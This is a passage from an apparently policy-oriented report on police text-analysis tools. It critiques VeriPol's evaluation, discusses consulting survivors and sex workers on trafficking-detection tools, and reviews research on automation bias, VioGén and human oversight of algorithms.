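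The developers reported an accuracy of 91.5%, with a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 90.3%. They left out one report at a time, trained the model on the others and then scored the one left out. The settings they give for the other methods they tried imply a single list of 160 features, which suggests that they selected the features from all the reports before the test began. If so, each report had already influenced the model used to score it, and the reported accuracy is too high.

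Two other officers classified 659 of the same reports and were right 76% and 73% of the time, against 93% for VeriPol. The correct answers came from the first officer's classification, so the comparison partly measures how well VeriPol had learned that officer's judgement, and not only whether a formula classifies reports better than experts do.

The developers also didn't know what share of robbery reports were false. Officially, police had proved only 3.98% of reports in 2015 to be false. The developers argued that the real figure could be far higher because 81% of cases remained open, and gave a rough estimate of 57%, the rate in the department that had proved the most false reports. Given the tool's published sensitivity and specificity, about 93% of the reports it flagged would be false if 57% of all reports were. At the official rate, only 28% would be, and the rest would come from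 people who had really been robbed. The official rate is probably too low, since police don't catch every lie, but an unsolved case is not evidence of a false report, and one department's results are a weak basis for a national estimate.

### Confessions after a flag

In June 2017, the developers tried VeriPol in ten police departments in Murcia and Málaga, for a week in each area. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report that 83.54% of the complainants police questioned after a high score confessed to lying. The researchers describe this as a lower limit on the tool's precision, because some liars may not have confessed.

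That follows only if no honest complainant confessed. Suppose *p* is the share of people questioned who had lied, *c* the share of liars who confess and *f* the share of honest people who confess anyway. Then

share confessing = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If *f* is zero, *p* must be at least 83.54%. If every liar and a quarter of the honest complainants confessed, *p* would be about 78%. If 90% of liars and a quarter of the honest complainants confessed, *p* would be about 90%. The pilot did not measure *c* or *f*, so the published figure could be too high or too low.

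*f* may not have been zero. An officer who has just seen a high score from a tool advertised as more than 90% accurate may question someone harder and give less weight to their answers. A shaken robbery victim might then falsely confess to lying to end the interview. Nothing published shows that this happened in Murcia or Málaga, but the developers' calculation doesn't allow for false confessions, even though their paper cites research on them.

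A flag can contaminate the evidence used to test it. A high score leads police to question a complainant, the questioning produces a confession of lying, and the confession then counts as proof that the score was right. Complainants with low scores don't face the same questioning, so any lies among them are likely to stay hidden. If the force later retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will learn from confessions its own scores helped to produce.

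The increase in closed cases is also hard to interpret. The developers' table shows that police closed 80 reports as false during the pilot, but their text gives 25 and 39 for the two areas, a total of 64. Either figure is well above the average of about 15 for the whole of June in earlier years. However, Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados, in *Applications of Data Science in Policing*, explain that police ran the software on every open violent robbery case from 2017 as well as the new ones. Two visiting specialists in false reports trained the local officers and supervised the work. Clearing five months of open cases with expert help would probably have raised the total without any software. All 21 officers who answered a survey thought VeriPol could be useful, but their answers don't show how much of the increase came from the software rather than the specialists.

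A better trial would have hidden the scores from investigators until they had recorded their conclusions. They could have taken a random sample of reports with high and low scores and looked for independent evidence, such as camera footage, phone locations or an insurance claim for an item the complainant still had. They could still have used confessions that other evidence supported. Including low-scoring reports would have shown how many lies VeriPol missed, without requiring investigators to interrogate robbery victims at random.

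### VeriPol in use

Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018) announced the tool's national launch that October and gave its accuracy as over 80%, while the police put it at more than 90%. The lower figure probably came from the pilot and the higher one from the laboratory test. An officer could not tell from either figure how likely a particular flag was to be right.

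By October 2020, police had run about 84,000 complaints through the software. A source at the interior ministry told AlgorithmWatch that the software flagged about one in 20. That doesn't fit the published results, because a tool with a specificity of 90.3% would flag nearly one report in ten even if nobody lied. Police may have raised the threshold, or the software may have behaved differently on ordinary reports, which by then included pickpocketing and bag-snatching. In either case, the published accuracy no longer described the tool officers were using.

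In 2019 police analysed 49,702 complaints with VeriPol and, using other evidence as well, concluded that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. This is close to the official rate for robberies before the tool existed. In 2022 they analysed only 3,762 complaints and found 511 (13.6%) to be false. The rise might mean that VeriPol had improved or, equally, that officers had begun to use it only on complaints they already doubted.

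Several officers told AlgorithmWatch that they had received no proper training and found the tool inaccurate or ill-suited to their work. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025) reports that a station in Vigo stopped using it for lack of training. Civio also describes a University of Valencia review that criticised the small training sample, the 57% estimate, the use of officers' wording and the failure to account for differences in language across Spain. Martínez Garay's *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025) reports that the review was finished in November 2022 but not released until September 2024.

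The National Police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024 because, the interior ministry said, it was not valid in court proceedings. That leaves open whether the tool could detect false reports, and the ministry refused to give Civio figures on its use that might have helped settle this. After six years and tens of thousands of complaints, the police had not published how many honest victims VeriPol had wrongly flagged.

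## Involving survivors, sex workers and specialists

VeriPol was trained to recognise false reports using one officer's classifications, and other officers complained only after the national launch that it was poorly suited to their work. A force planning a tool for escort advertisements can consult a wider range of people much earlier, including those who have written or appeared in such advertisements. They can explain why someone would write "in-calls only" and what happens to a woman when police act on it, although they can't know from experience alone whether the phrase predicts trafficking.

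### Whom to ask and when

| Group | What they can contribute | When to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking survivors | How traffickers controlled them; which kinds of police contact help or frighten victims | When choosing indicators, interpreting results and planning what officers do after a flag |
| Sex workers who were not trafficked | Innocent reasons for suspicious wording; examples of non-trafficking advertisements | Before data collection, and regularly after launch |
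| Investigators | What they search for and what evidence they can obtain beyond the text | When defining the task and during trials |
| Victim advocates | Why victims avoid police or post advertisements under duress | When writing the labelling rules and planning the response to flags |
| Linguists | Whether a shared phrase is distinctive or common in a dialect or trade | When building and testing a linking tool |
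| Statisticians | How many cases a test needs and who bears the errors | Before data collection and during evaluation |
| Lawyers | What the crime consists of and how police may use the data | Before anyone labels data or buys a tool |

Some of these people can prevent mistakes that later tests would not reveal. Lugo-Graulich's study of escort advertisements, for instance, did not count survival sex (sex in exchange for money, food or a place to sleep) as trafficking unless somebody else controlled the person. Her report acknowledges that federal law treats it as trafficking, but assumes that these people advertise much as independent sex workers do. That choice is defensible in a study of wording, but if a force used the same labels to train a tool for finding children, a lawyer should point out that the training data would not label a homeless 16-year-old selling sex alone as a victim,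 although the law would consider them one.

Linguists and statisticians can work together on false links. A statistician can use the kind of count that Alipoormolabashi and colleagues made to find which innocent advertisers come up most often in searches. A linguist can then examine whether those people share a dialect or all filled in the same template.

Sex workers may be the first to notice that a tool is going out of date. Those in Lugo-Graulich's study reported that after Backpage closed, many of the remaining sites used checkboxes and left less room for free text. A tool trained on Backpage has less text to analyse on such sites, and repeating the original test would not reveal this.

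### The focus groups in the American indicator study

Lugo-Graulich's team held three focus groups by telephone between August and October 2018, before the main data collection. One included 11 police and prosecution staff and two victim advocates, another included seven survivors of sex trafficking, and the last included five sex workers who were not being trafficked. Each call lasted about an hour, and the team interviewed people who couldn't attend.

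The groups influenced what the team measured. Investigators asked it to record the age stated in each advertisement, because they believed anyone listed as under 23 was probably a minor. Police, prosecutors and survivors suggested looking for photographs with hidden faces. Sex workers proposed adding "tribute" to the list of words for payment. They also suggested comparing prices with the local average, but the sample was too small for this.

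The team did not follow every suggestion. The police, prosecutors and advocates proposed labelling cases only as trafficking or undetermined, because a case file never contains everything that happened. Their concern was reasonable, but the study needed non-trafficking advertisements for comparison, so the team used "yes", "no" and "unknown" instead.

People in the same group also disagreed. One practitioner considered signs of trafficking, such as a phone number belonging to a man, "fairly obvious", but the others did not think such signs were enough. Lugo-Graulich adds that some independent sex workers employ managers for tasks such as security, and that traffickers often register phones in their victims' names. Several police and prosecution staff said nobody would sell sex if they had a choice. Someone who believes that will see an unwilling victim in photographs that a sex worker would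 interpret differently.

In July 2021 the team showed its initial results to the groups and asked for help interpreting them. Some of the original participants had dropped out by then.

### Whose expectations the data supported

The table compares what the groups said in 2018 with what the team later found.

| Feature of the advertisement | Why survivors or police found it suspicious | Sex workers' explanation | Result |
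|---|---|---|---|
| Venue, such as "in-calls only" | Someone is watching the woman at a hotel | She is safer in a place she controls | No reliable association |
| Client screening, such as "no law enforcement" | A trafficker has coached her | She sets terms to stay safe | No association found |
| Hidden face | It is code for a younger person | No specific explanation reported | No association found |
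| Refusing clients of some ethnicities | A pimp is keeping rivals away | It may be her own preference | No association found |
| "Can bring a friend" | One person controls several women | Women travel together for safety and share costs | No association found |
| "New in town" | Traffickers move victims around | Independent workers tour, and novelty attracts clients | More common without trafficking |
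| Language suggesting youth | The person may be a minor | It is ordinary marketing | Associated with trafficking |

Lugo-Graulich concludes that the results supported the sex workers' interpretations most of the time. This is fair, but it slightly overstates the strength of the evidence. The sex workers mostly predicted that a feature would make no difference, and a study with so few non-trafficking advertisements will often find no difference even where one exists. The result for "new in town" is better evidence for their view, because the difference was clear and contradicted what survivors and police expected.

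Youthful language showed the opposite pattern, although police had used it to select some of the cases. The woman's ethnicity also predicted trafficking. Survivors had suggested that the word "Asian" might be a sign of trafficking. In one of the study's accounts, the sex workers call it "strange" for an independent worker to mention ethnicity, and in the other they regard it as marketing.

Several results surprised the survivors, including those for venue and hidden faces. Most had left their traffickers years earlier, and someone else had usually posted their advertisements. They knew a great deal about how traffickers had controlled them, but not necessarily about how independent workers advertise. Police had a similar problem. All the agencies the team visited had run stings in which officers called the numbers in advertisements showing young-looking people. The stings usually uncovered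 little trafficking, and at least two agencies had stopped running them.

Sex workers also suggested combinations of signs that might indicate trafficking, such as three or more people who move every few days without seeming to know the usual route between cities. The closest combination tested, several people plus language about travel, did not predict trafficking. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer (2021), in *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, nevertheless recommend that investigators consider the sex workers' suggestions while researchers test them on larger samples. Waiting for those tests would be safer, because several signs that police trusted did not predict trafficking when tested.

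### When experts label the same advertisements

Researchers often use experts' labels in place of case outcomes, but experts can disagree widely. Lugo-Graulich describes a 2016 study by Alvari and colleagues in which a police officer and a survivor each labelled the same 150 advertisements. One marked 38 as trafficking and the other marked 139. They agreed on 35 of the 150, or 23%. If each had marked the same number at random, they would have agreed on about 43.

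Alvari's team used a single police expert for a follow-up study. This removed the disagreement from the data but did not resolve the uncertainty about who was right.

In *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models*, Tong, Jones and colleagues (2017) had three trafficking specialists label over 10,000 advertisements for a dataset called Trafficking-10k. The specialists rated whether they thought each advertisement was suspicious, on a seven-point scale from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". On 1,000 advertisements that all three labelled, any two of them agreed 83% of the time on average.

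Two police officers then labelled smaller sets, one of 500 advertisements and one of 100, and agreed with the specialists 62% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure how often the officers or the specialists were right, or how often the two officers agreed with each other.

Some agreement also happens by luck. About 32% of the advertisements in the dataset ended up as suspected trafficking, and two people handing out yes-or-no labels at random in that proportion would agree about 57% of the time. Tong and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

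alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The specialists had an alpha of 0.62 among themselves and 0.42 with the officers.

However, the 83% and 62% may not be comparable. When there are only two possible answers, chance produces disagreement at most about half the time, so 62% agreement can't give an alpha much above 0.24. The alpha of 0.42 suggests that the comparison with the officers used more than two answers. If so, "Likely yes" and "Certainly yes" may have counted as a disagreement, and the 62% may understate how closely the officers agreed with the specialists.

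Tong and colleagues attribute the gap to the officers' experience, which was limited to local advertisements. That may partly explain it, but the specialists could also have shared a mistaken habit. In *TRAFFICVIS*, Vajiac, Chau and colleagues criticise the labels as noisy and biased, because advertisements containing the word "Asian" were far more likely to be labelled as trafficking, whether or not they involved it. At least two later research teams trained models on the same dataset, so any such bias could have passed into their work.

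A force that has to use expert labels should keep each expert's answer and reasons, not just the majority view. Advertisements the experts disagree on are good candidates for a check against case files. Those they agree on need some checking too, since all the experts may have learned the same false rule.

### Designing TrafficVis with experts

Vajiac and colleagues involved experts much more closely in designing TrafficVis, a program for exploring groups of escort advertisements. It groups advertisements with similar wording, joins groups that share details such as a phone number or image, and shows where and when the advertisements appeared. A user then rates how likely each group is to involve trafficking, spam, a scam, independent sex work or a massage parlour.

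For nine months the developers received weekly feedback from two experts, who became co-authors. One was a researcher at Marinus Analytics, which makes software for finding trafficking. The other was a survivor who had spent 20 years helping trafficked minors. Their feedback made the program easier to use. The experts hadn't realised, for example, that clicking on a row would show the advertisements behind it, so the developers added a menu with instructions. They also reduced the colours marking differences between texts from five to two, because an ordinary officer wouldn't need the finer distinctions.

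Four experts then tried the finished program on ten groups of advertisements that the developers had picked by hand. Two were the co-authors, one worked for Marinus, which had supplied the data, and one was a master's student in criminology. They were enthusiastic and took an average of 2 minutes 36 seconds per group. The survivor estimated that other methods would take 20 to 30 minutes, but the developers did not time anyone using them.

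The experts could judge whether TrafficVis's screen was clear, but they had no case outcomes to check their labels against. Between them, they rated three of the ten groups as most likely trafficking. Two cited phrases such as "new in town" as signs of trafficking, and two cited advertisements for several women. Lugo-Graulich's data supported neither sign, so TrafficVis may have helped the experts apply doubtful rules faster. The developers plan to train algorithms on labels made this way, which would mean treating the experts' opinions as ground truth.

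The program also ranks large groups of similar advertisements as more suspicious, partly because its developers assume that traffickers entirely control what their victims' advertisements say. Lugo-Graulich cites Vanessa Bouché's 2015 survey of survivors, in which traffickers had sole control of posting in only 56% of cases. Survivors in Lugo-Graulich's own focus group noted that unrelated advertisers also copy one another.

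No police officers took part in the evaluation, although the developers hoped police would use the program. Vajiac and colleagues explain that officers are busy and not always willing to test tools. They also describe the liberties of independent sex workers as one of their largest concerns, but name no sex workers among the people they consulted. Their main safeguard is to vet the officers who get access, and sex workers could have told them whether that was reassuring.

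The survivor thought prosecutors could justify using TrafficVis in court because its methods are open to inspection, but a lawyer should decide whether they could. Seeing why the program grouped two advertisements helps a defendant challenge the link, but it doesn't make the link correct.

### The Maastricht questions for authorship tools

Consulting the right people is easier if each has specific questions to answer. *Responsible Guidelines for Authorship Attribution Tasks in NLP* (Saxena, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2025) provides a questionnaire for this purpose, which is also in Saxena's thesis at Maastricht University. The questions follow four principles: privacy and data protection, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, and the tool's wider effects on society.

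The guidelines divide a project into design and planning, development and validation, and deployment and feedback. They assign responsibilities to system designers, project managers, developers, testers and end-users, who in police work would be the investigators. This makes it less likely that the developer and the police will each assume the other has dealt with privacy. The questions also show where the principles conflict. Keeping more personal data may make links more accurate, for instance, but it exposes more people if the data leaks.

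The researchers tried the guidelines on Saxena's IDTraffickers dataset. Applying them to a real project is more useful than only stating principles, but the researchers were reviewing their own work, so a force should have someone outside the project check the answers.

All five roles belong to people who build or use the tool. The women whose advertisements it compares have no role, so a force should add questions on their behalf. If an analyst finds that a link is wrong, who can correct it, and will the correction reach every record that used the link? If a woman learns that police have connected her with a trafficker, whom can she ask to review the link? An advocate or a sex worker is likely to press for answers even when a developer sees the lack of a correction or review process as only a missing feature.

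### Pay, safety and the power to say no

Police and academics usually attend consultations as part of their jobs, but a survivor may have to give up a day's earnings, and people who can't afford to do that will stay away. Forces should pay survivors and sex workers at the rate they would pay other consultants, including for preparation. They should also ask how each person wants to be paid, because a payment could affect someone's benefits or reveal their involvement to a partner. Nobody should lose the fee for criticising the project or leaving early.

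Developers can learn what an advertisement might mean without asking survivors to describe their abuse. Sending the questions in advance lets people refuse some of them or decide not to take part. Lugo-Graulich's team accepted individual interviews and written answers, which suit people who don't want to speak in a group. Even reading old advertisements can be distressing, so participants should be able to stop at any point and speak to a support worker they have already met.

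Confidentiality is a bigger problem when police run the consultation, because a sex worker who explains how she advertises may be admitting to a crime. An outside researcher can recruit participants, hold their names and give the force only a summary that identifies nobody. The researcher should explain beforehand what the law might require them to disclose, such as that a child is in danger. Separate meetings also help, since few sex workers will speak freely in front of officers who could arrest them. Some details also need to be kept from traffickers, and the experts who tested TrafficVis asked its developers not to publish certain keywords that the experts look for.

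Small panels can't represent everyone. Lugo-Graulich's team found survivors through a consultant's contacts and sex workers through rights advocates, and participants then suggested others. This is a practical way to reach people who have reason to hide, but the people it reaches tend to know one another and may share opinions. The two groups also overlapped, as one of the five sex workers had previously been trafficked. These five can't represent migrant women in massage businesses, where the study's indicators worked differently. Forces should recruit through several unconnected organisations, seek people with recent experience and repeat the exercise as websites change. A vote would not make a panel's opinion more accurate, so its suggestions still need testing.

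The hardest problem is consultation that can't change anything. One sex worker told Lugo-Graulich's team that publishing the research could be dangerous, because police might use it to target women who were not being trafficked. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer print this concern near the beginning of their guide for police, but officers can still ignore the warning.

A force should consult survivors, sex workers and specialists before it signs a contract, while it can still decide not to buy the tool. It should state in writing which decisions they can influence, and publish their advice with the force's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. A permanent ethics committee can do some of this work. West Midlands Police and the local police and crime commissioner set one up in 2019 to review proposed data tools and publish its advice, though the chief constable doesn't have to follow it. For high-risk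 tools, a force could also agree to pause a project if the committee objects, until the chief constable has answered the objection publicly.

Because the sex workers fear arrest, a force should also limit how officers use the tool. It could forbid officers to use the tool's flags to arrest anyone for selling sex, and let the panel's independent researcher check whether they comply by comparing the tool's logs with arrest records.

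## How investigators respond to a tool's advice

Even a well-tested tool is sometimes wrong, and most police forces rely on an officer or analyst to notice. People are often bad at this, though not always because they trust the software too much. Few experiments on this involve police, and hardly any involve text-analysis software, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of tool.

### Four ways that review fails

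In the first section's invented case, a linking tool suggests that one person runs two of the accounts sending a woman threats. If the link is wrong and the analyst approves it without enough checking, an unconnected person comes under suspicion. Relying too heavily on the tool in this way is automation bias, which takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the software raised no alarm, such as when an analyst doesn't look for a third account that the tool didn't suggest.

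The analyst may instead reject a correct link, and the detectives lose a good lead. Some people prefer human judgement even when they know the software is more accurate, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. An analyst who suspects the woman's former partner might accept a weak link to him and dismiss a stronger link to a stranger. A supervisor who saw the analyst accept some links and reject others might think she was checking them carefully.

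An early suggestion can also shape the evidence that investigators collect later. Once the tool has linked the former partner to the threats, detectives search his phone, question his neighbours and learn that he was home alone at the time of the threats. Several people whom nobody checked may also have been home alone then. When a supervisor reviews the file, the link seems to have independent support, although detectives found that support only because the tool's suggestion led them to investigate him.

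Interviews are particularly vulnerable to this. Milne and May, who study investigative interviewing, say that people reconstruct memories and can absorb details they encounter after the event, including from leading questions. A detective who has read the tool's suggestion might ask the woman whether the messages sounded like her former partner, and she may later remember thinking so herself. Discovering later that the tool was wrong would not restore her original memory. Milne and May also report from their ongoing research that people recall events less accurately after talking to an AI system that validates and elaborates on their accounts.

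*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 study of child-welfare screening discussed below, summarises earlier research on the causes of automation bias, which include complex tasks and time pressure. Police reviewers often face both. People who expect to justify their decisions to others are less prone to automation bias.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Two measures show how well people review a tool's output:

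over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no judgement on 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 20 of those errors but also overturn 45 right answers.

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts the answer | 855 cases, all right | 80 cases, all wrong |
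| Reviewer overturns the answer | 45 cases, now wrong | 20 cases, now right |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

Over-reliance is 80% (80 out of 100) and under-reliance is 5% (45 out of 900). The review therefore increased the number of errors from 100 to 125 (80 + 45). The reviewers would probably not realise this, because they could point to 20 real mistakes they caught.

Although 5% sounds low, it applies to nine times as many cases as the 80% does. If *e* is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *O* is over-reliance and *U* is under-reliance, then review reduces the number of errors only if

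*e* × (1 − *O*) > (1 − *e*) × *U*.

In the example, reviewers who catch a fifth of the tool's errors make the results less accurate overall if they also overturn more than 2.2% of its right answers. This limit is lower for more accurate tools.

This calculation gives every error equal weight, so a force should count missed cases and false alarms separately. For example, catching 20 death threats that investigators would otherwise miss would be well worth 45 unnecessary reviews.

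Both measures also require ground truth, so a force that records only how often staff accept a tool's output can't calculate either. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the aim for police as appropriate reliance, which means neither stubbornly rejecting AI recommendations nor complacently accepting them. A 90% acceptance rate could be appropriate or reckless, depending on the tool.

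### Experiments with officials and police officers

In 2023 the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias and selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

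In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result but also showed selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference.

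The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants might also differ from the earlier participants in other ways, or the effect in the second experiment might not be very stable.

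Finding no automation bias here means only that people did not favour an algorithm over a human expert who gave the same advice. Someone who trusted both too readily would show no bias on this test but would still approve a tool's mistakes.

For *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch police officers in May 2021. Of these, 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, giving 294 responses. The scenarios described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, officers chose which of two locations to go to to cut off the offenders' escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the locations.

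The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location officers would favour. For example, officers said that cash-machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars, so a location near the motorway matched their instincts. The system recommended this location to some participants and the other location to the rest. It also gave some participants a short reason for its choice.

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their professional judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in matching advice at about 5.3 on average, with or without an explanation. Their average trust in conflicting advice was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The effect of matching was statistically significant, but the effect of explanations was not.

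Officers in Selten and colleagues' study trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, but even conflicting advice scored above the middle of the trust scale. The paper's conclusion that officers trust only confirming advice is therefore too strong. The effect on behaviour may also be small. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, so the trust gap of about 0.4 points between matching and conflicting advice would by itself raise the odds by only about 10%.

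The question put to officers in the experiment also had no right answer, because nobody knew which way the imaginary robbers had gone. The experiment can therefore show that officers' opinions affect their trust in the system's advice, but not whether they overruled it wisely. Selten and colleagues are hopeful that officers will catch advice that conflicts with their experience. But they point out that officers won't correct an error that matches their own prejudice, and that an unbiased tool may fail to change a biased officer's mind.

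*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text explanations, image explanations and a combination of the two in an experiment on predictive policing with retired police officers and members of the public. The combination increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions, and no type of explanation helped people trust it to the right degree. This is a poor result for a force that hopes explanations will make its reviewers more critical.

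The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) describes another experiment, which was under way in the summer of 2026. It is for a master's dissertation on counter-terrorism analysis at Brunel University, due for completion in September. People with experience of police or intelligence work read an ambiguous case containing five possible warning signs, including online searches and travel, each with an innocent explanation. A control group decides without AI, while four other groups see a simulated risk score, a figure for the model's accuracy and a suggested action. The study is also meant to test whether analysts feel less responsible when the software's output seems to settle the matter.

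The researcher sought at least 120 participants, or about 24 in each group. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to about 86% in the share who recommend action. Because the case has no correct answer, the results may show how much a score influences analysts but can't show whether it misleads them.

### Spanish officers and the VioGén score

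Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence. An officer asks a woman questions, such as whether her attacker used a weapon, and enters the answers. The software turns them into a risk level, which helps determine what protection she gets, such as occasional checks or regular patrols near her home. Officers can change the level, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes them raising it when they see a greater danger.

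Police officers leave the VioGén score unchanged 95% of the time, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which attributes the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. Either officers' behaviour had barely changed or the officials were repeating the old study.

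Eticas, which audits algorithms, infers that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let it decide for them. That may well be true, but the 95% acceptance rate does not prove it, because it does not show whether officers' changes correct errors or introduce them. Suppose, to simplify, that 100 of every 1,000 scores are wrong and officers change 50, accepting the other 95%. If all 50 changes correct errors, officers catch half of the tool's mistakes and 50 errors remain. If all 50 replace a right score with a wrong one, officers catch none and 150 errors remain.

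The New York Times also found that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had received a negligible or low risk score. This is a serious warning against treating a low score as reassurance. But the system puts most women in the lower categories, so many killings would fall there even if the score were fairly informative. In November 2024, it classified about 85% of the women in active cases as facing little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Women with higher scores also received more protection, which may have prevented some killings.

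To find out whether officers relied too much on the score, reviewers would have to read the 55 files and establish what each officer knew at the time. If a woman had described a recent threat that the questionnaire didn't capture, her officer had a reason to raise the score. If nothing in the file suggested unusual danger, even a careful officer would probably have accepted the score. The reviewers should also read files of women with similar scores who came to no harm, because a threat can look like an obvious warning once the reader knows that a killing followed.

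Workload may be part of the explanation. Estévez Mendoza, cited by Eticas, suggests that officers become less willing to question the score when they are busier. Raising a woman's risk level can also commit a station to patrols it can't easily provide, so an officer may accept a low score without believing it.

Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which drops the "no risk" label and requires police to enter more information about each woman. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set 30 June 2025 as the new protocol's start date. Its preamble lists more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007 and 31,352 police users, but not how often users changed a score. Removing the "no risk" label may stop some officers from dismissing a case, but they could come to treat the next lowest label the same way.

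### When people and software do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, software alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's advice, as usually happens in policing.

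On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary.

People and software together outperformed either alone when the people were better to start with (*g* = 0.46), but they did worse than the software alone when the software was better (*g* = −0.54).

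One set of experiments illustrates both patterns. In one experiment, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software's advice, which was still below the 73% that the software achieved alone. In another experiment, people had to identify birds in photographs. The software alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

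Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software. If so, officers may be least able to correct a tool on the tasks where a force most wants one. VeriPol's developers reported that their software classified robbery reports more accurately than two experienced officers. If that comparison had been sound, officers who overruled the software would probably have made its results worse.

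Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 of the comparisons, because most experimenters did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

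The newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experiments that included explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so a force can't use either average to predict how its own analysts will perform.

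### From other tools to text

The hotel reviews test is the closest of the experiments described above to police text analysis, since people had to judge whether a piece of writing was honest. But a wrong answer had no consequences, and participants couldn't investigate the author. The AutoAnalysis studies also include tasks with text, but their average covers many other kinds of work. The Dutch police experiment concerned escape routes, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used predictions about teachers, and VioGén scores the answers to a questionnaire.

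How these findings apply may depend on what the text tool produces. Analysts who receive a proposed link between two advertisements seldom have an opinion about who wrote them. They may therefore show less selective adherence than Selten's officers, who had firm ideas about how robbers escape, but they may also have less reason to question the tool. None of the experiments described here tested this.

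Officers often have strong beliefs about what trafficking looks like, and these may affect how they respond to a tool that labels advertisements as likely trafficking. In Lugo-Graulich's study, police considered phrases such as "new in town" suspicious, although that phrase was more common in advertisements without trafficking. An officer with that belief might accept every incorrect flag on an advertisement that contains the phrase and reject a correct flag on one that doesn't look suspicious. The final list of advertisements would then reflect the officer's belief, even if the tool had learned a more accurate rule.

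When software drafts a summary, the officer may have only a finished account to read, with no separate recommendation to accept or reject. Milne and May warn that experts rely more on AI when its output is confident and well formatted. An officer may therefore rely more on a polished summary, even if it is inaccurate.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues that oversight rules ask people to do something they mostly can't do, and that they also make bad tools look acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

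Green identifies three conditions that these documents set for meaningful involvement and argues that none reliably protects anyone. First, reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, but they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, have often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Second, reviewers must understand how the algorithm works, but explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Third, they must weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

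Green's evidence on police comes from facial recognition. Officers in London judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

Green sees a more basic problem behind these failures. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Green argues that if an agency trusts a tool so little that it wants staff to overrule it regularly, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

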